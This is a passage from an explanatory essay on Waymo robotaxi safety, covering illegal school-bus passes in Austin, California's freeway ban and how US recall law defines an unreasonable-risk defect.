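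The district's request might also have done more harm than good. If Waymo's figures are right, ten weeks without robotaxis during bus hours would cause about 0.1 serious injuries on Austin's roads. To match that, about one in 150 passes would have to seriously injure a child. Twenty-four harmless passes are too few to rule out that rate, but evidence from human drivers suggests the real rate is much lower.

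This is the best argument for Waymo's refusal, and better than the one the company gave in public. But it probably overstates the harm of a restriction. Robotaxis drive some of their miles empty between passengers, and people who drive themselves instead don't add those miles. Some passengers would take a bus or stay at home. A calculation with a fixed *T* also leaves out that a restriction that keeps the company off the road during its busiest hours gives it a reason to finish the repair sooner.

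The argument works only against taking the cars off the road. It doesn't justify rejecting the less drastic measures that Koopman suggested, such as waiting behind every stationary school bus, which would have removed much of the risk and kept nearly all of the benefit. As far as Koopman knows, Waymo didn't adopt them.

California's freeway ban is a narrow restriction of this kind, since it leaves Waymo free to operate on ordinary streets. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the incursions into roadworks an "imminent hazard" to public safety, although they had injured nobody. Waymo can't use its published record to show that the ban leads to more deaths, because that record excludes freeways. The ban may still make some trips more dangerous, since some passengers will now travel on the freeway with a human driver. Waymo must show that its cars can deal with construction zones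 and emergency vehicles before the department will lift the ban.

### What the law counts as a defect

American law allows a recall before anyone is hurt. The federal vehicle safety statute protects the public against an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury in them.

General Motors disputed how far this goes in two cases that a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1977. One concerned a steering part in old Cadillacs that could break and leave the driver unable to steer. General Motors argued that the part usually broke at low speed, such as during parking, so it rarely hurt anyone. The court rejected this argument because a sudden loss of steering is plainly dangerous and nobody can be sure it will happen only while parking.

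The other case was about carburettors that could leak fuel and start engine fires. General Motors pointed to the small number of injuries. The court answered that Congress had meant the law to prevent serious injuries from known defects, not merely to respond after they happened. The ruling rejected the injury claim decades before companies sold rides in driverless cars.

In 2016 NHTSA published guidance that applied the same approach to automated driving technology, including its software. To judge whether a risk is unreasonable, the agency considers how likely the harm is, how often it might occur and how severe it would be. These are roughly the quantities in the race calculation, with severity added. If the possible harm is serious enough, it matters less that it would be rare. A car that might hit a child can therefore have a safety defect even if *p* is small, which is consistent with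 Waymo's decision to file a recall over school buses although no collisions had been reported.

People can still disagree about what counts as "unreasonable." Every car carries some risk, and the law does not require manufacturers to remove all of it. A single odd incident may not be enough to establish a defect, but 19 illegal passes in one city are much stronger evidence.

A recall does not by itself take the vehicles off the road while engineers work on the defect. In Austin, the school district could only ask Waymo for a restriction, and Waymo declined. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles could impose one because it controls the permits.
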